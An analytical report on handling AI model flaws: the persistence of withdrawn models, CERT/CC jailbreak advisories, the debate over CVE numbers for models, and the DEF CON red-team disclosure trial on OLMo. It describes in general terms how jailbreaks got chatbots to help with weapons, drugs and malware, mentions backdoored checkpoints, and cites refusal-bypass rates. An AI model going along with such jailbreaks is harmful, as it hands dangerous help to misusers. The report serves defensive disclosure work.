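404 Media concluded that WizardLM-2 "effectively can never be removed from the internet". That is very likely true, but withdrawing a model could still be worthwhile if far fewer people used it as a result. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the best case for testing this because download figures are available from before and after its withdrawal.

People downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face more than six million times in the month before Runway withdrew it, according to a count that IEEE Spectrum attributes to Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute. An unofficial copy then appeared on the same site, and its owner last updated it on 7 September 2024, nine days after the withdrawal. Hugging Face showed 3.77 million downloads for this copy in April 2025 and 2.36 million that November.

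The last figure is about 60% below the original one, but the withdrawal does not explain all of that drop. Newer image generators were attracting users, and some people had moved to other copies. The same unofficial account also offers a related model for editing parts of a picture, whose downloads fell from 3.31 million to 476,000 between April and November 2025. That was long after Runway's withdrawal, so download counts can evidently fall sharply for other reasons. The last figure, 2.36 million, is still a lot of downloads for a model that its maintainer no longer offers.

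Copies of less popular models may reach few people. The Ollama copy of WizardLM-2 showed 212 downloads about a year after its upload. Other copies existed elsewhere, so this figure is a poor measure of total use, but someone looking for a model is more likely to find a prominent official page than one of these copies.

Some hosting companies also ignored the withdrawals. In September 2025, DeepInfra still offered Stable Diffusion 1.5 under Runway's name and described it as the most widely used version. In October 2025, 18 months after Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, Novita AI was selling access to it under a name beginning with "microsoft". A customer could easily have assumed that Microsoft still supported the model and had finished testing it. There is no public example of a host dropping either model because its maintainer had withdrawn it.

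Hosting companies matter more for WizardLM-2 than for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The largest WizardLM-2 model is too big for most home computers, so many people would have lost access if the main hosting companies had removed it. Almost anyone with a gaming computer can run Stable Diffusion 1.5, so access to that model depends mainly on the websites that distribute its files.

Thorn argues in Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* that hosting sites as well as developers can reduce the risk by removing such models. When someone re-uploaded the original LAION-5B dataset to Hugging Face, a staff member, yjernite, pointed out in *Legal issue(s)* that some of the content broke the site's rules and recommended replacing the dataset with the cleaned version or removing it. Yet the unofficial copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still on the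 site more than a year after Runway withdrew the model. The two cases differ because the old dataset contains links to illegal pictures, while the model contains only parameters.

A ban on one site can also send models to another. Civitai banned models designed to recreate the likenesses of real people after pressure from its payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. More than a week later the models were still there, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

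Hubs could block exact re-uploads fairly easily by comparing file hashes. Compressing or converting the model changes the hash and would evade the block, but many re-uploaders don't bother. One of them, M-vdBerg, advertises that the files are unchanged. Blocking exact copies would make a model harder to find without making it unavailable. The maintainer would have to tell the hub that it had withdrawn the model for safety reasons and wanted copies removed.

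### The page that disappears with the model

Deleting a model's page also removes the obvious place for a warning. Runway's Hugging Face account now carries a short note saying that Runway no longer maintains an account there and directing visitors to more recent image generators. The note does not mention the training data.

Some users learned that the model's page was gone only when their software stopped working. Diffusers, a widely used software library for image generators, had relied on Runway's page for settings when it loaded certain other models. After the page disappeared, Nair, who posts on Hugging Face about the library, explained that people with a saved copy could continue as before and that others could point their software to another copy. This advice restored access to the model.

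A user, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, later got an error page when trying to download the model. They took it for a problem with their licence and asked Hugging Face's forum to reset their access. Another user replied that the repository no longer existed and recommended the unofficial copy, which had the same content. The first user ended up with the withdrawn model anyway, without seeing any warning about how Runway had trained it.

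People who copy a model decide what to tell visitors to their own pages. For one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes Runway's original as "now deprecated", a word programmers use for anything old and unsupported. M-vdBerg was more careful with Mage-Flow. He or she kept Microsoft's original documentation, repeated that the model was only for research, and added that the new page came with no safety review.

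A maintainer could avoid most of this by deleting the files but keeping the page. The page could give the reason for the withdrawal, list the affected versions by hash and recommend a replacement. It would reach people following old links, including those whose software had just broken, and give hosting companies specific information to act on. Runway could have done this in a few sentences, even if the deletion was as routine as the company said.

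## The CERT/CC jailbreak notes and the dispute over CVE numbers for models

Outsiders can publish advisories and CVE records about a software product whether or not its maker cooperates. The coordination centre CERT/CC has also published advisories about AI models. But jailbreaks fit awkwardly into a system built for software, and the people who run that system disagree about whether models should get CVE numbers.

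### One advisory and seven companies

On 25 April 2025 CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211), a note about two jailbreaks that worked on most of the best-known chatbots with almost no change to the text. According to the note, the first, reported by Dave Kuszmar, affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. The second, reported by Jacob Liddle, affected all of these except Meta AI. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but thought their success on so many services pointed to a shared weakness.

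CERT/CC notified seven companies before publishing. The note contains a statement from only one of them.

| Company | Notified in 2025 | Status, first jailbreak | Status, second jailbreak | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | Not affected | Unknown | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Anthropic | 6 March | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Google | 6 March | Unknown | Unknown | None |
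| Mistral AI | 6 March | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| OpenAI | 6 March | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Meta | 18 March | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| X | 8 April | Unknown | Unknown | None |

Microsoft is missing from this list, although CERT/CC counted its Copilot among the affected services.

The example sent to DeepSeek apparently showed its chatbot revealing a system prompt and internal parameters. DeepSeek replied that the model had made these up, so no information had leaked. It therefore considered the report a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability", and said it would keep improving the model's protection.

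An invented system prompt does no damage, so DeepSeek had a good answer to that part of the report. But CERT/CC was mainly concerned that the jailbreaks got chatbots to help with things like weapons, drugs and malware, and DeepSeek did not deny this. "Not affected" normally means that a product doesn't have the flaw, whereas DeepSeek seems to have meant that the jailbreak worked but didn't count as a vulnerability.

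The difference matters because many companies rely on software to read advisories. CERT/CC publishes a machine-readable copy of the note, but its format allows only two statuses, affected and not affected, so the copy omits the six companies whose status is unknown. The only product it lists is "DeepSeek Products", marked as not affected by the first jailbreak. A program that read this file would find no affected product, no version and no CVE number.

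CERT/CC also wrote that various affected vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. The note includes only DeepSeek's statement, which does not mention a specific change. Other companies may have told CERT/CC about fixes privately, but their customers can't tell which ones did.

People running open-weight models learned even less. DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral AI all had models available for download, but the note covers their chatbots and names no checkpoints. Someone running Llama or R1 would have had to obtain the jailbreaks and try them to find out whether their model was vulnerable.

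### The earlier note on ChatGPT

Three months earlier, CERT/CC had published a similar note, VU#733789, about a jailbreak of a single hosted product, ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Kuszmar had reported that jailbreak too. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published the note on 30 January 2025. Its staff reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row. ChatGPT removed their message for violating its usage policies but still answered it.

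CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) reports that OpenAI had mitigated the problem. It quotes a spokesperson who thanked the finder and said OpenAI was constantly working to make its models more robust, but who did not explain what the company had changed. CERT/CC could report a single outcome because OpenAI controlled every copy of the product.

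The vendor table at the bottom of the same page still lists OpenAI's status as unknown, with no statement received by CERT/CC. The table evidently did not reflect what CERT/CC knew, so the six blank entries in the April note are weak evidence that those companies ignored the report.

### Whether a number belongs to a method or a model

CERT/CC had been considering for years how to catalogue flaws in AI. In March 2020 it published VU#425163, a note about machine-learning classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker who can influence such a classifier's input can make it give the wrong answer. For example, a small change to an image of a stop sign may cause the classifier to label it a speed limit sign. The note applied to a whole class of technology, so no single company could release a patch for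 the flaw.

Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) presented a thought experiment in *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* about what would change if flaws like this received CVE numbers. They considered assigning the number either to the algorithm, meaning the general method, or to the "model object", a particular trained model. For each option, they went through the stages of handling a vulnerability, from discovery to response.

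The choice matters because, as Spring and colleagues explain, a CVE number marks a vulnerability in a product or protocol and applies to every instance of that product. CVE numbers do not mark categories of vulnerabilities, which are listed separately in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE).

VU#425163 describes something close to a category of flaws. A jailbreak of one checkpoint fits a CVE number better, because a checkpoint is as fixed as a software version.

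### What the CVE rules allow

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), the organisations that assign the numbers, follow a common set of rules. The current version, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules define a vulnerability in two parts: a weakness in a product that people can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy.

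Most jailbreaks do not meet the first part. Someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon has not stolen private data, altered anyone's files or stopped a service from working. Jailbreaks are more likely to meet the second part, but that depends on whether a rule such as "refuse to help build weapons" counts as a security policy. CERT/CC's own definition of a vulnerability, as Spring and colleagues quote it, is based only on the second part, which may explain why CERT/CC was willing to publish notes about jailbreaks.

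Under another rule, CNAs should not usually treat bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection or protection technique as a vulnerability. Refusal training and filters are both imperfect in this sense, so the rule counts against treating jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

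The rule has exceptions for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and for specific vulnerabilities in a technique's implementation. The bypass of Meta's Prompt Guard filter seems to fit the second exception, since it relied on a particular fault in how the filter processed text, which Meta later addressed. Refusals arguably fit the first exception if a few lines of text defeat them 99% of the time, as happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

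Several other rules favour assigning a number:

- A CNA must not refuse solely because the technology is AI. Notes from a CVE Program (2024) workshop sum up this change as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!"
- A CNA should assign a number whether or not a fix exists.
- A CNA should disclose a vulnerability and number it if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the CNA or the maker needs to act. Someone else almost always needs to act when the flaw is in a downloaded model.
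- A CNA that still cannot decide after a reasonable effort should assign the number.

If the maker of a product is a CNA, it usually gets the first chance to assign a number. If it declines to number a publicly disclosed problem, or has announced in advance that it will not number problems of that type, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it directs another CNA to assign the number.

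In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026) discussed one such dispute, in which an unnamed company had not regarded a reported problem as a vulnerability. The CNA that had disputed this eventually published the record itself. MITRE, the American non-profit that runs much of the programme, also accepts requests for CVE numbers directly from the person who found a flaw if the product's maker is not a CNA and either won't request a number or can't be reached.

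The rules therefore let a CNA refuse to assign a CVE number to an ordinary jailbreak, but it could also assign one, especially if the jailbreak worked on a downloadable model. The decision depends largely on what the CNA thinks CVE numbers are for.

### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also publishes open-weight models, gives the most detailed argument against assigning CVE numbers to models in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It sorts the problems for which people propose model CVEs into three groups. The first is faults in the software that loads or serves the model, and NVIDIA would assign the CVE to that software. The second is tampering with weights or training data, which NVIDIA would leave to supply chain security. The third is statistical behaviours, such as memorising training data or giving in to adversarial prompts, which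 NVIDIA does not consider vulnerabilities.

NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website's form and the website passes them to its database. The database correctly runs the commands it receives, so the programmer fixes the website. By the same reasoning, a jailbroken model is only computing answers from its parameters, so the application around it should limit who can use the model, watch for malicious requests and filter the answers.

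NVIDIA thinks a model should get a CVE number only if it has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and if the problem is specific enough to that model that a number would help users identify and fix it. In its view, models almost never meet either condition. Any model that people can query freely is open to the same families of attack, so a number would only mark a weakness that all of them share.

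The first half of this argument is weak. A program with a bug also does exactly what its code specifies, and nobody concludes that the bug must be somewhere else. The relevant test is whether the product does what its maker intended. Databases are not designed to judge whether a command is malicious, but maintainers train models to refuse harmful requests and publish scores for how well the models do it. A jailbreak therefore makes the model fail at something its maintainer built it to do.

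NVIDIA's second question is harder to answer. A CVE record for a model's vulnerability to jailbreaks would be useless, because every customer should already assume it. CVE numbers are valuable when they lead someone to install a patch or take a precaution, and thousands of entries with no remedy would make the useful ones harder to find.

Some jailbreaks, however, are specific enough to fix. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's hosted model. Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic then trained a better filter, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and that CAISI verified the result. NVIDIA could reply that this proves its point, since Anthropic made the repair in a filter around the model. But the repair still began with a report of a specific attack on one product.

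NVIDIA allows one exception, for deliberately backdoored models. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding malicious examples to a model's training data, so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a secret trigger. NVIDIA accepts that such a model may deserve a CVE number, because the poisoned weights are a "discrete, trackable artifact". The CVE rules similarly allow a number for a product that someone has modified to make it malicious.

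This exception is hard to confine to sabotage. A company that has downloaded a poisoned checkpoint needs to know which files are dangerous so that it can replace them, and it needs the same information if the maintainer accidentally introduced an equally specific and reproducible flaw. A better reason to treat backdoors differently is that other models don't have them, whereas all models are somewhat susceptible to jailbreaks. But that reason doesn't apply to a particular jailbreak that works on only some models.

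### What CVE numbers already cover

CVE numbers cover many problems in the software around open-weight models, including unsafe loading. Some checkpoint formats can hold program code as well as parameters, and some software runs that code when it opens the file. A person who opens a malicious checkpoint in such software can lose control of their computer before the model produces any output. NVIDIA argues that the CVE number should be assigned to the loading software, since switching to a safe format or to different software removes the danger.

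Another is prompt injection, in which an attacker gets an application to pass malicious instructions to its model, often by hiding them in a document or web page. In November 2026 one public database listed 29 CVE records under the relevant CWE category, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. There are probably more prompt injection records, because CNAs can file them under other categories.

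One of the 29 concerns DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source program made by the developer esengine, not by DeepSeek. Its record lists the affected versions from 2.0 to 2.52.0, identifies the patch and recommends upgrading to version 2.53.0. The Luxembourg security centre CIRCL lists a similar record for GitLab, a platform for software developers, with three ranges of affected versions. Users of either product can tell from their version number whether they need to act. CERT/CC's April note did not provide this kind of information.

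These fixes change the application but not the model. A model that followed hidden instructions inside DeepSeek-Reasonix would presumably follow them in another program without the same protection. According to CWE's guidance, if the main concern is jailbreaking, the root cause might be a different weakness, so this category doesn't settle how to classify a jailbreak.

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, tried to count the AI-related records among about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. There were too many to read by hand, so Maugeri built a system of AI agents to sort each record into one of three groups, with some agents checking the work of others.

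| Group | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| Traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial attacks on AI | 0.52% | 670 |

The numbers in the last column are estimates calculated from Maugeri's rounded percentages. The adversarial group is the smallest and the least certain. If the agents wrongly put one record in 200 into it, the mistakes would come to about 640 records, nearly as many as the whole group.

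The general pattern is still believable because it matches how CNAs describe their work. About two-thirds of the AI-related records concern familiar software problems. Adversarial records became more common from 2024, but Maugeri found that many types of attack in NIST's standard classification were still underrepresented. The study covered only problems with CVE numbers, so it can't show how many jailbreaks researchers published without one.

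### OpenAI's policy and an unpublished playbook

OpenAI is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products. In a policy dated 20 November 2025, OpenAI (2025) excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", including jailbreaks and hallucinations, from CVE numbering and asks people to report them through other channels. It generally assigns numbers to security vulnerabilities in software it distributes, including those that users must act to resolve, but generally not to problems on its own servers.

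This policy makes sense for ChatGPT, because when OpenAI can fix a problem for everyone, customers don't need to do anything in response to a CVE number. But users of gpt-oss would have to deal with a jailbreak themselves, and a public record would be most useful for that sort of problem. The policy excludes such jailbreaks because they concern safety.

Under the CVE rules, OpenAI's announcement is not necessarily final. A researcher who had published a jailbreak of gpt-oss could take it to a Root, which would have to decide whether the jailbreak was a vulnerability and might well agree with OpenAI.

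CNAs have little official guidance on such decisions. In June 2024 the CVE Board (2024) agreed to set up a temporary group to discuss AI, which became the CVE AI Working Group. The group surveyed its volunteer specialists about which AI problems they would assign CVE numbers to, and the CVE Board (2025) heard in January 2025 that the results were "surprisingly mixed".

By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), it covers unsafe model loading and prompt injection, and emphasises that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's position, though "most" allows exceptions. The Board had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

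The CVE Program does not appear to have published it in either form. Since then, much of the programme's attention has gone to ordinary software bugs, which AI tools now find faster than people can deal with them. More than 700 people registered for a CVE Program (2026) forum on this problem in July 2026. Participants reported sharply higher workloads, many duplicate and false reports, and demands they found difficult to sustain. Whatever the rules permit, this is a practical argument against numbering jailbreaks now, because the people who would have to check each one are already overwhelmed.

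### The case for an identifier

The simplest argument for numbering flaws is that people need a shared way to refer to them. At the July forum, Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security argued that CVE exists to solve a naming problem, and that a growing list is not in itself a bad sign. The V3.2 jailbreak that FAR.AI reused on DeepSeek's V4-Pro has no common name. If another team tested it on a newer model, readers might not realise that both teams had used the same attack. The security company Zafran argues that AI problems take longer to get from discovery to a fix because they lack identifiers.

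Users could also learn from a record which checkpoints have the flaw. Under the CVE rules, each record must list at least one product as affected or possibly affected, and should identify any fixed versions. A status can remain unknown if nobody has investigated. Users of an open-weight model could see from such a record that no fix exists and that they need to take their own precautions.

The record would also remain available after the maintainer lost interest in the model. CNAs should assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in products that no longer receive fixes, and must mark records that cover only such products. People running a withdrawn model could then find a warning even after its maintainer deleted the model's page.

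A CVE number would not show how serious a jailbreak is. Software has a separate scoring system for severity, and Anthropic points out that jailbreaks have no agreed equivalent. In June 2026 it proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Resilient Cyber lists the proposal's four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak posted on social media would score high for being easy to find, but might matter little if the model contained no dangerous information.

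### One jailbreak on two checkpoints

DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4-Pro are a good test of both positions because the same published text worked on both models. If a CNA had given this jailbreak a CVE number, the record could have looked something like this by late November 2026.

| Model | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | Affected | Someone posted the jailbreak for this model |
| V4-Pro, April preview | Affected | It succeeded on 100% of requests in FAR.AI's test |
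| V4-Pro-0813 | Unknown | No published test of this jailbreak |
| V4.1-Flash | Unknown | No published test of this jailbreak |
| Derivatives of these models | Unknown | Each needs its own test |
| Fixed version | None known | DeepSeek has not announced one |

A company hosting the April version of V4-Pro could find this record by searching for the model's name and decide to add a filter. A company thinking of moving to the August version would see that nobody had publicly checked whether the jailbreak still worked. DeepSeek might have benefited most if the record had existed before April, because its staff would have had a specific test to run on V4-Pro before releasing it.

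The CVE record would cover one piece of text and two named checkpoints, and anyone with the files could repeat the test. NVIDIA's objection that assigning a CVE number only restates a general truth therefore doesn't apply here. FAR.AI did not run the jailbreak on other companies' models, so it may not work on all of them.

But the example also shows a problem with using CVE numbers for jailbreaks. In software, a vulnerability is a mistake in the code, and an exploit is a way to take advantage of it. A good patch corrects the mistake, which stops every exploit that depends on it. Researchers have an exploit that works on V3.2 and V4-Pro, but they can't identify the mistake behind it. The two models might share a weakness because DeepSeek trained them on similar data, or they might have different weaknesses that the same text happens to exploit.

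The CVE rules are little help with this. Products that share the same vulnerable code must share one number. They should get separate numbers if they don't share the code or if the CNA can't tell whether they do. Separate numbers would split the jailbreak into two records and obscure the most useful fact about it, that it worked on both models. The CNA could explain the connection in each record, or avoid the problem by treating V3.2 and V4-Pro as two versions of one product.

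It would also be hard to decide when to mark the flaw as fixed. Blocking the exact text would still let reworded versions through. When a fix is incomplete, the rules allow a CNA to treat what remains as a new vulnerability or keep it under the old number. Giving every rewording a new number would soon make the list unmanageable, but if they all shared one, DeepSeek might never be able to close the record. If retraining made the attack work less often without stopping it, neither "affected" nor "unaffected" would describe the result well.

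A more workable approach would be to number the attack and attach dated test results for each checkpoint. "Fixed" would then mean only that the attack no longer worked in a specified test, but a host could act on that limited claim. The CVE format could hold such a record awkwardly, and a reporting system designed for AI flaws could do so more naturally. NVIDIA is right that CVE numbers are a poor way to record that models in general are easy to jailbreak, but its argument is much less convincing for a specific, repeatable jailbreak of a model that people have already downloaded.

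Misusers could also learn from the published record which checkpoints to try, though this adds little risk if the jailbreak is already public, like the one for V3.2. For an unpublished jailbreak, the CNA would have to leave the text out of the record, and hosts would need a private way to get it to test their own copies.

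## OLMo: a reporting process built for model flaws

Most jailbreaks do not meet the CVE rules' definition of a vulnerability, which is the same for every product. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed judging a model instead by whether it behaves as its maintainer said it should in the documentation. In August 2024, hackers tried out the idea on OLMo, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), at DEF CON, a large annual security conference.

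### Judging a model by its own documentation

In Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a flaw is unexpected behaviour outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design". This definition is narrower than the usual one because it depends on what the maintainer has written down. The intent is what the model is for and how well it should perform, and the scope sets the limits, including known problems that the maintainer doesn't expect to fix within a year.

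One example in the proposal is a malware detector whose maker promises it will flag at most one harmless file in 1,000 and miss at most one malicious file in ten. A customer who finds an easy way to get most viruses past the detector has found a flaw, but a single missed virus doesn't count as one because the maker already said the detector could miss some.

The same behaviour can therefore be a flaw in one model and not in another. Cattell and colleagues point out that Meta wrote an extensive model card for Llama 2, while Mistral AI released a base model for other developers to build on and described it only briefly. An outsider reporting a flaw in Mistral's model has much less documentation to compare its behaviour with.

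This gives maintainers a reason to promise as little as possible. The proposal lists, as an acceptable statement of scope, that a model has no protections and that prompt injections don't count. A "common use" clause partly remedies this by bringing a purpose into scope if enough people use the model for it, even if the maintainer never mentioned it. The proposal doesn't set the threshold, and the clause would be hard to apply to an open-weight model because the maintainer can't see what people do with their own copies.

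### From a report to a ruling

A reporter submits a set of inputs, the outputs they produced, and an argument that these contradict the model card. The maintainer first checks that the examples support the reporter's claim, then decides whether the behaviour is in scope and violates the stated intent. The maintainer may ask for more data, or reject the report if the examples look statistically unrepresentative.

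A reporter who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel. The appeal matters most when a company replies that its own figures show no problem, since outsiders usually can't see those figures. The panel could inspect them in confidence and decide whether they refute the report. The system would keep the examples from accepted reports and rerun them from time to time.

### The trial at DEF CON

The trial was called Generative Red Team 2. A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. AI Village, a community that runs AI events at DEF CON, organised the trial in about three months. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part over two days and submitted 200 reports. Participants received $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

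Participants tested OLMo together with WildGuard, a companion filter that Ai2 publishes separately. The organisers wrote a new model card for the event, with deliberately ambitious claims. One claim was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups.

A panel of staff from Ai2 and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, acted as the company receiving the reports. AI Village had promised that independent experts would settle any disputes, but McGregor and colleagues describe no appeals to them. Volunteers did help participants argue their cases to the panel. The trial therefore provides good evidence about how a maintainer can handle reports but almost none about whether independent adjudication works.

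The panel graded each report on three criteria, set out in AI Village's *Rubric*:

- Significance: whether the behaviour violated the model card seriously enough to justify changing the card or the model.
- Consistency: whether published tests already covered the behaviour. A report that contradicted an existing test needed stronger evidence.
- Evidence: whether the reporter had chosen the examples soundly and collected enough of them.

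Although the rubric mentioned changing the model, the panel paid for changes to the card. Before the event, the panel explained this rule in AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, which suggested looking for hazardous uses that the card didn't cover or groups of people whom existing safety tests had left out.

### Why one jailbreak was not enough

Security researchers are used to proving a vulnerability with one working example. In *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) explain why this works badly for language models. A model that refuses 99% of requests for toxic text will still produce a vast amount of it if enough people ask. If each successful prompt counted as a vulnerability, the maintainer might have to disclose billions, many with the same cause.

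The panel wanted to know how often the model failed on a whole category of requests. Suppose a model card lists a 10% rate of answering malicious requests. If that figure is right, someone who tries 20 different malicious requests will get three or more answers about a third of the time, so three answers are little reason to doubt it. Six or more answers would occur only about 1% of the time, so getting that many is good evidence that the figure is wrong. Twenty prompts can therefore reveal a large gap between the listed and actual rates, but detecting a smaller gap takes many more.

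This only works if the reporter chose the prompts fairly. Anyone can make a model look bad by trying 200 prompts and reporting only the 20 that triggered the flaw. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so the panel could check for this. The panel's spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

Few participants knew how to produce this kind of evidence, so the organisers changed the payments after half a day of judging. According to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, a report that justified changing the model card would now earn $500, ten times the original bounty, while a single prompt that violated the card would earn $50. The panel went back over the existing reports and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. Because people could produce jailbreaks in bulk, the panel stopped paying $50 for them. A jailbreak could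 still earn $500 if it revealed a more general failure.

### The report on legal advice

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, won the prize for the best single report. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes how Shea-Blymyer earned a first bounty for a jailbreak, then decided to attack the model card instead of the model.

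The card presented OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model and did not mention legal advice. Shea-Blymyer asked OLMo for help with laws that didn't exist, and it confidently summarised them. The first version of the report contained eight prompts, with statistics on how often each produced false information. The panel replied that the report was close to earning the larger bounty but needed 20 different prompts. Shea-Blymyer wrote 12 more and resubmitted the report.

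The panel accepted the new version, which met the significance criterion because the card seemed to endorse a use that could harm people, and the 20 prompts showed that the failure was not due to chance. Ai2 and its partners added a warning that the model might accidentally give professional advice, and that this should not replace advice from a qualified person.

McGregor and colleagues mention that Ai2 had already ruled out legal advice in other documentation, which the participants hadn't seen. The flaw in the winning report was therefore that the model card lacked a warning Ai2 had given elsewhere, and the remedy was to copy it over. This was still worth doing, since a developer is more likely to read a model's card than its maintainer's general policies.

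The warning did not make OLMo less likely to invent laws. McGregor and colleagues expect it to "substantially" reduce the likelihood that responsible users will repeat two incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing invented cases. They give no measurements to support this, and it seems optimistic. The warning could persuade a developer not to build a legal assistant on OLMo, but a lawyer using someone else's chatbot would probably never see it.

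Adding a warning for each bad use is also a slow way to document a model that people can use for almost anything. McGregor and colleagues discuss the alternative of listing the uses for which the maintainer has evidence of safety and treating everything else as unsupported. This would describe more accurately what the maintainer has tested, but few companies would want to market a general-purpose model with a short list of approved uses. McGregor and colleagues think a mixture of the two is probably best.

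### A report without statistics

Dustin Farley, who was new to AI testing, describes a less successful report in his *Generative Red Team 2 Review*. He won $2,350 in total, the same amount as an unnamed security engineer in McGregor and colleagues' account. The panel had rejected the engineer's early jailbreaks because each was a single example.

The panel returned one of Farley's first reports and asked him to quote the part of the model card he was disputing and compare the failure rate stated there with the one he had observed. He learned to do this, and stayed up until three in the morning to run 20 prompts 25 times each. One of his later reports showed that a simple alteration to malicious requests lowered the refusal rate from 90% to between 66% and 72%, which meant the model answered roughly three times as many of them. The panel added these figures to the card and paid him $500.

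Another of Farley's reports contained prompts and answers but no failure rate. The panel was still waiting for one on the last day, and Farley had no time left to count the results. Without a rate, nobody could compare the model's behaviour with its model card, so the report failed for lack of evidence and earned nothing.

The DEF CON panel had 200 reports to judge in a weekend. It rejected this one without finding that the flaw was imaginary, so OLMo's users can't infer from the rejection whether the problem was real. A maintainer with a permanent reporting process could have left the report open for a week, or counted the results itself from the recorded answers.

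Requiring statistics is reasonable for measuring how often a filter fails, but poorly suited to failures that should never happen even once, such as revealing a private person's medical records. Cattell and colleagues recognise that some single incidents are serious enough to count as flaws, but leave them to be judged case by case. On the second day, the panel also began to require reports in English because its members had struggled to grade answers in Japanese and Korean. That was practical for a weekend event, but a maintainer with users around the world would miss many flaws if it did the same.

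Farley alone received $1,350 in smaller bounties and a bonus for his body of work, which left enough money for at most 12 reports to earn the full $500. The panel most often rejected reports for offering one more example of a known type of failure.

### What changed in OLMo

McGregor and colleagues report that participants found several jailbreaks that Ai2's safety work had not accounted for. They write that "the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard will benefit" from the reports, but do not describe any change to either model's weights.

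The public files suggest that Ai2 did not replace the model's weights between DEF CON and May 2025. Its *OLMo-7B-0724-Instruct-hf* page holds the version of OLMo released in July 2024, which is probably the one that participants tested or one very close to it. In May 2025 the weights on that page were about ten months old, and Ai2 had changed only a small configuration file.

The improved documentation doesn't seem to have reached that page either. The panel edited a card in a separate repository for the event. In February 2025, Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 7B July 2024 Instruct* (2024) did not warn about legal advice or mention the reduced refusal rate, though it did advise users to check the model's factual claims. Someone who downloaded OLMo in the usual way would have had to know about the DEF CON trial to find the results.

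The public card also states that the model has no safety filter and no safety training data. People who downloaded OLMo without WildGuard probably had a system that refused far fewer malicious requests than the one at DEF CON. The 90% refusal rate and the lower rate Farley measured apply only to OLMo and WildGuard used together.

The result also depended on how the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo. While judging reports, the panel discovered that harmful requests were being sent back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo could ignore, instead of being blocked outright. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants had no way of knowing about it. A developer with the same setup could solve the problem by returning a prewritten refusal instead of sending the request back to OLMo, without changing either model's weights.

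Later OLMo models may have improved. Ai2's *OLMo 2 1124 7B RM* page describes the next generation as having "limited safety training". Ai2's *Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct* page gives the newer model a safety score of 89.5, compared with 84.2 for OLMo 2 32B, but also warns that users can easily get harmful content from it. The page doesn't mention the flaws found at DEF CON, and a higher average score can't show whether Ai2 fixed them. Ai2 could check with fairly little effort by running the recorded prompts on the new model, but it does not appear to have published such a test.

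People who designed or ran the trial wrote the main account of it, and the two participants who described it in detail both won prizes. A participant whose reports the panel rejected might have been less enthusiastic, but the winners' accounts agree with the organisers' on the main points, including the confusing rules on the first day. Both winners also got help in person, Farley from the panel and Shea-Blymyer from one of the organisers, which is hard to provide outside a conference. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* (2025), the organisers announced a third event, to be held online.

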